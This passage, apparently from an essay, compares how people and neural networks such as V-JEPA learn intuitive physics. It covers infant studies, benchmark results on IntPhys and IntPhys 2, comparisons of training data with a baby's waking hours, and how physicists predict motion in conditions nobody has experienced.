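One explanation for people's better performance is mental simulation. In 2013 Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have an "internal physics engine". Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, describe it as running coarse, probabilistic simulations of a scene over short periods. For example, to judge whether a stack of plates will fall, a person might imagine what happens next in ten slightly different versions of the stack, because they are unsure exactly where each plate is. If the plates fall in seven of them, the person would be fairly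 confident that the real stack will fall.

A mental simulation could handle new combinations well, because the same rules apply to a stack nobody has seen before. But like a robot's simulator, it would give wrong predictions in orbit unless the person knew that gravity was different and could change it in the simulation.

### Extending a learned curve

Psychologists test extrapolation more directly with function-learning experiments. A participant sees a value of one quantity, guesses the corresponding value of another and then learns the right answer. After many rounds, the experimenter asks about values outside the range used in training. In influential 1997 experiments by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, and in later ones, people who had learned part of a curve tended to extend it roughly as a straight line.

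This is much like how a ReLU network behaves. This evidence suggests that people have no general ability to infer a curved relationship from a limited part of it.

But people and the network may extrapolate in a straight line for different reasons. The network's design allows only a straight line, whereas a person might use one as a default and abandon it after noticing, for example, that the distance a ball falls grows with the square of the time.

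Kang and colleagues' video networks failed to extrapolate even the motion of balls at constant speed, where a straight-line extrapolation is correct. This does not prove that people extrapolate better, because participants in function-learning experiments judge one simple quantity from another, while the networks first had to locate a ball in compressed images. A fair comparison would give people and networks the same numbers or the same clips.

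### What infants expect

Babies cannot draw a path or answer questions about one, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. They might show one ball that rolls behind a screen and reappears, and another that never comes out. If babies look longer at the second event, researchers take this as a sign of surprise. Babies might also look longer because they prefer one picture to the other. Experimenters usually show them similar scenes beforehand until the novelty wears off, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

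Su and colleagues conclude from decades of such experiments that infants under one year old know that hidden objects continue to exist and that objects move along continuous paths. Expectations about gravity may develop later. In one experiment, seven-month-olds expected falling objects to speed up and rising objects to slow down, but five-month-olds did not.

Some expectations seem to be present from birth. Shortly after birth, humans and some other animals prefer upright moving stick figures of animals to upside-down ones. *Realizing the gravity of the simulation*, a study of how people adapt to simulated low gravity, gives the example of bats, whose success in approaching prey by echolocation implies an innate grasp of the speed of sound. Evolution can supply such expectations because the relevant conditions stayed much the same for many generations, but it could not have prepared anyone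 in the same way to catch a ball in orbit.

According to the core knowledge hypothesis, humans have innate or early-developing systems for reasoning about objects, space and number. If these systems are necessary, a network without them should struggle to learn what babies know. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with V-JEPA, a video model from Meta.

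### Testing networks for surprise

V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of videos as lists of numbers rather than as pixels. Its encoder converts video into these numbers, which can leave out unpredictable detail. Its predictor then estimates the numbers for a hidden portion from those for the visible portion. V-JEPA has no built-in representation of objects.

The researchers tested the trained network by giving it the opening frames of a clip and having it predict the encoder's numbers for the frames that followed. They then ran the encoder on the actual frames and used the distance between the two sets of numbers as a measure of surprise. Each test consisted of two nearly identical clips, only one of which was physically possible. The network passed if the measured surprise was greater for the impossible clip, so guessing would be right half the time.

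V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Untrained versions of the network scored close to chance, as did VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two models that answer in text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The text models took a different form of the test, in which they had to identify the impossible video in each pair. For each physical property, the researchers used the opening clip length that gave each model its best result.

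On a separate set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well on every property tested as people recruited online. Both made more mistakes when the impossible event happened behind an obstacle.

The results were much weaker for interactions between objects. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98% on tests of whether objects need support, compared with 58% for untrained networks. But it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on tests of collisions or of whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos or too fast for the network's frame rate, and that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

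Success on IntPhys shows that a network without innate knowledge of objects can learn to make some of the distinctions infants make. This does not mean that infants learn them in the same way, since newborns could begin with useful expectations that the network lacked.

### A harder test

IntPhys 2, a later benchmark, uses more complex scenes, with changing light and shadows, more natural obstacles and cameras that sometimes move. Su and colleagues tested four networks on it, including one they trained on SAYCam, a collection of videos from cameras worn by three young children. They wanted to know whether video that resembles a child's experience is more useful than internet video.

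| Learner | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours from several collections | 52% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's videos | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| People | Not applicable | 96% |

All four networks were at or slightly above chance, and neither the child's viewpoint nor the much larger collection helped noticeably. The network trained on tutorials came from Garrido and colleagues, who had found that it scored above 70% on every IntPhys property they tested. Its drop to 54% suggests that what it had learned depended on features of the simpler scenes and did not transfer to more realistic ones.

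The surprise measure may account for part of the failure. When Su and colleagues plotted surprise from frame to frame, the curves for possible and impossible videos were very similar, so a little noise could change which had the higher average. A network might also contain relevant information that this score does not capture. People scored 96% on the benchmark, so the clips contained enough evidence to tell most of the possible events from the impossible ones. The networks' low scores are therefore failures of particular systems or of the way researchers tested them, not limits on every learner.

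The human score is not evidence that people extrapolate well. Recognising that an object cannot vanish under ordinary conditions does not require predicting motion at an unfamiliar speed or under different gravity. The networks date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not establish what newer models can do.

### Counting hours of experience

People often say that children learn physics from far less data than machines do, and a comparison with one model, V-JEPA 2, supports this. If a baby is awake for ten hours a day, it will have had about 3,650 waking hours by its first birthday. At that rate, it would need more than 470 years to accumulate the 1.73 million hours used to train the model.

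The V-JEPA network trained on tutorials had 128 hours of video, which is less than two weeks of a baby's waking time. But the researchers ran the network through those hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. Whether it used less data than a baby therefore depends on whether repeated viewings count.

An hour of experience also gives a baby and a network different information. Online tutorials show many different rooms, people and tools, while a baby may spend most of a day in one house. But the baby also hears, touches and feels its own movements. It can choose to drop a spoon repeatedly from a high chair, so some of its experience comes from its own interventions. SAYCam leaves most of this out. It records only about two hours a week from each child, and a network trained on the videos cannot move the camera or pick up a toy.

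Counting hours of experience also leaves out what each learner had before its first hour. A baby's brain evolved over a long time, while a network usually starts from random numbers in a design that engineers refined over years of experiments. Nobody knows how to convert either history into hours of video, so a baby's rapid progress does not by itself show that its learning procedure is more efficient than a network's.

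More limited comparisons are sounder. Testing people and a network on the same clips shows which is currently better at that task, however each acquired the ability. Comparing trained and untrained copies of a network shows what training added. Researchers could isolate the effect of video type by training identical networks on equal amounts of each type. Su and colleagues came close, but their network had fewer parameters than the one trained on tutorials and was trained on more hours of video. As they acknowledge, SAYCam also captures only a small part of a child's visual experience, so a larger collection might give a different result.

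### Predicting what nobody has experienced

Before anyone stood on the Moon in 1969, physicists knew how fast a ball would fall there. The Moon has about 1/81 of the Earth's mass and 27% of its radius. In Newton's theory, gravity at the surface is proportional to the mass divided by the square of the radius, so lunar gravity is 1/(81 × 0.27²), or about a sixth, of the Earth's. Physicists based this prediction on measurements of the Moon and a law that astronomers had tested on many other bodies, rather than on anyone's skill at catching or intuition about falling.

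Jörges and López-Moliner recount that astronauts working on slopes in lunar gravity sometimes felt that the ground was flat. Knowing the correct value of lunar gravity did not prevent this. A person can have an accurate theory of a new environment and still misperceive it, which is another reason to separate scientific knowledge from skill when comparing people with machines.

Experiments can also remove the need to extrapolate. Suppose someone wants to predict the speed of a table-tennis ball after a 10-metre fall but cannot drop one that far. They can blow air upwards past the ball and increase the flow until it hovers, at about 8.4 metres per second. The drag then equals the ball's weight, so the drag parameter k is g/v², or about 0.14 per metre. The speed after falling a distance h is

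v = √((g/k)(1 − e^(−2kh)))

which gives about 8.1 metres per second for a 10-metre fall. The calculation assumes that drag grows with the square of the speed, but the experimenter can test this by fixing the ball to a scale and measuring the force at different airspeeds. A fall of 10 metres is still outside the range of heights they have tried, but the speeds involved are now within the range they have measured.

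Most people can look up the drag on a sphere, because engineers have published measurements over a wide range of speeds. Much of the human advantage over a network trained on short drops comes from access to such records and the ability to add to them. People can then use mathematics to predict what will happen in one situation from measurements made in another. Scientific theories can still fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them, as Newton's theory of gravity did for Mercury's orbit.

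AI systems that learn from text share much of this advantage. A language model can use the drag equation and a table of measurements from text to calculate the speed of the falling ball without observing any drops, short or long.

What a language model has read may not help it interpret a video. Gemini 1.5 Pro's training text almost certainly included many statements that solid objects do not vanish, yet Garrido and colleagues found that the model was close to chance at choosing the impossible video from a pair. Later models may have closed this gap, but the result shows that a machine, like a person, can know a physical fact in words and still fail to use it in visual prediction. Developers therefore need to test a robot directly to find out whether it can use what a language model has read.

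Published records also omit much of what experimenters know, such as how a faulty sensor behaves or which attempts failed before one succeeded. They cannot contain measurements that nobody has made, such as one that would decide between theories of quantum gravity.
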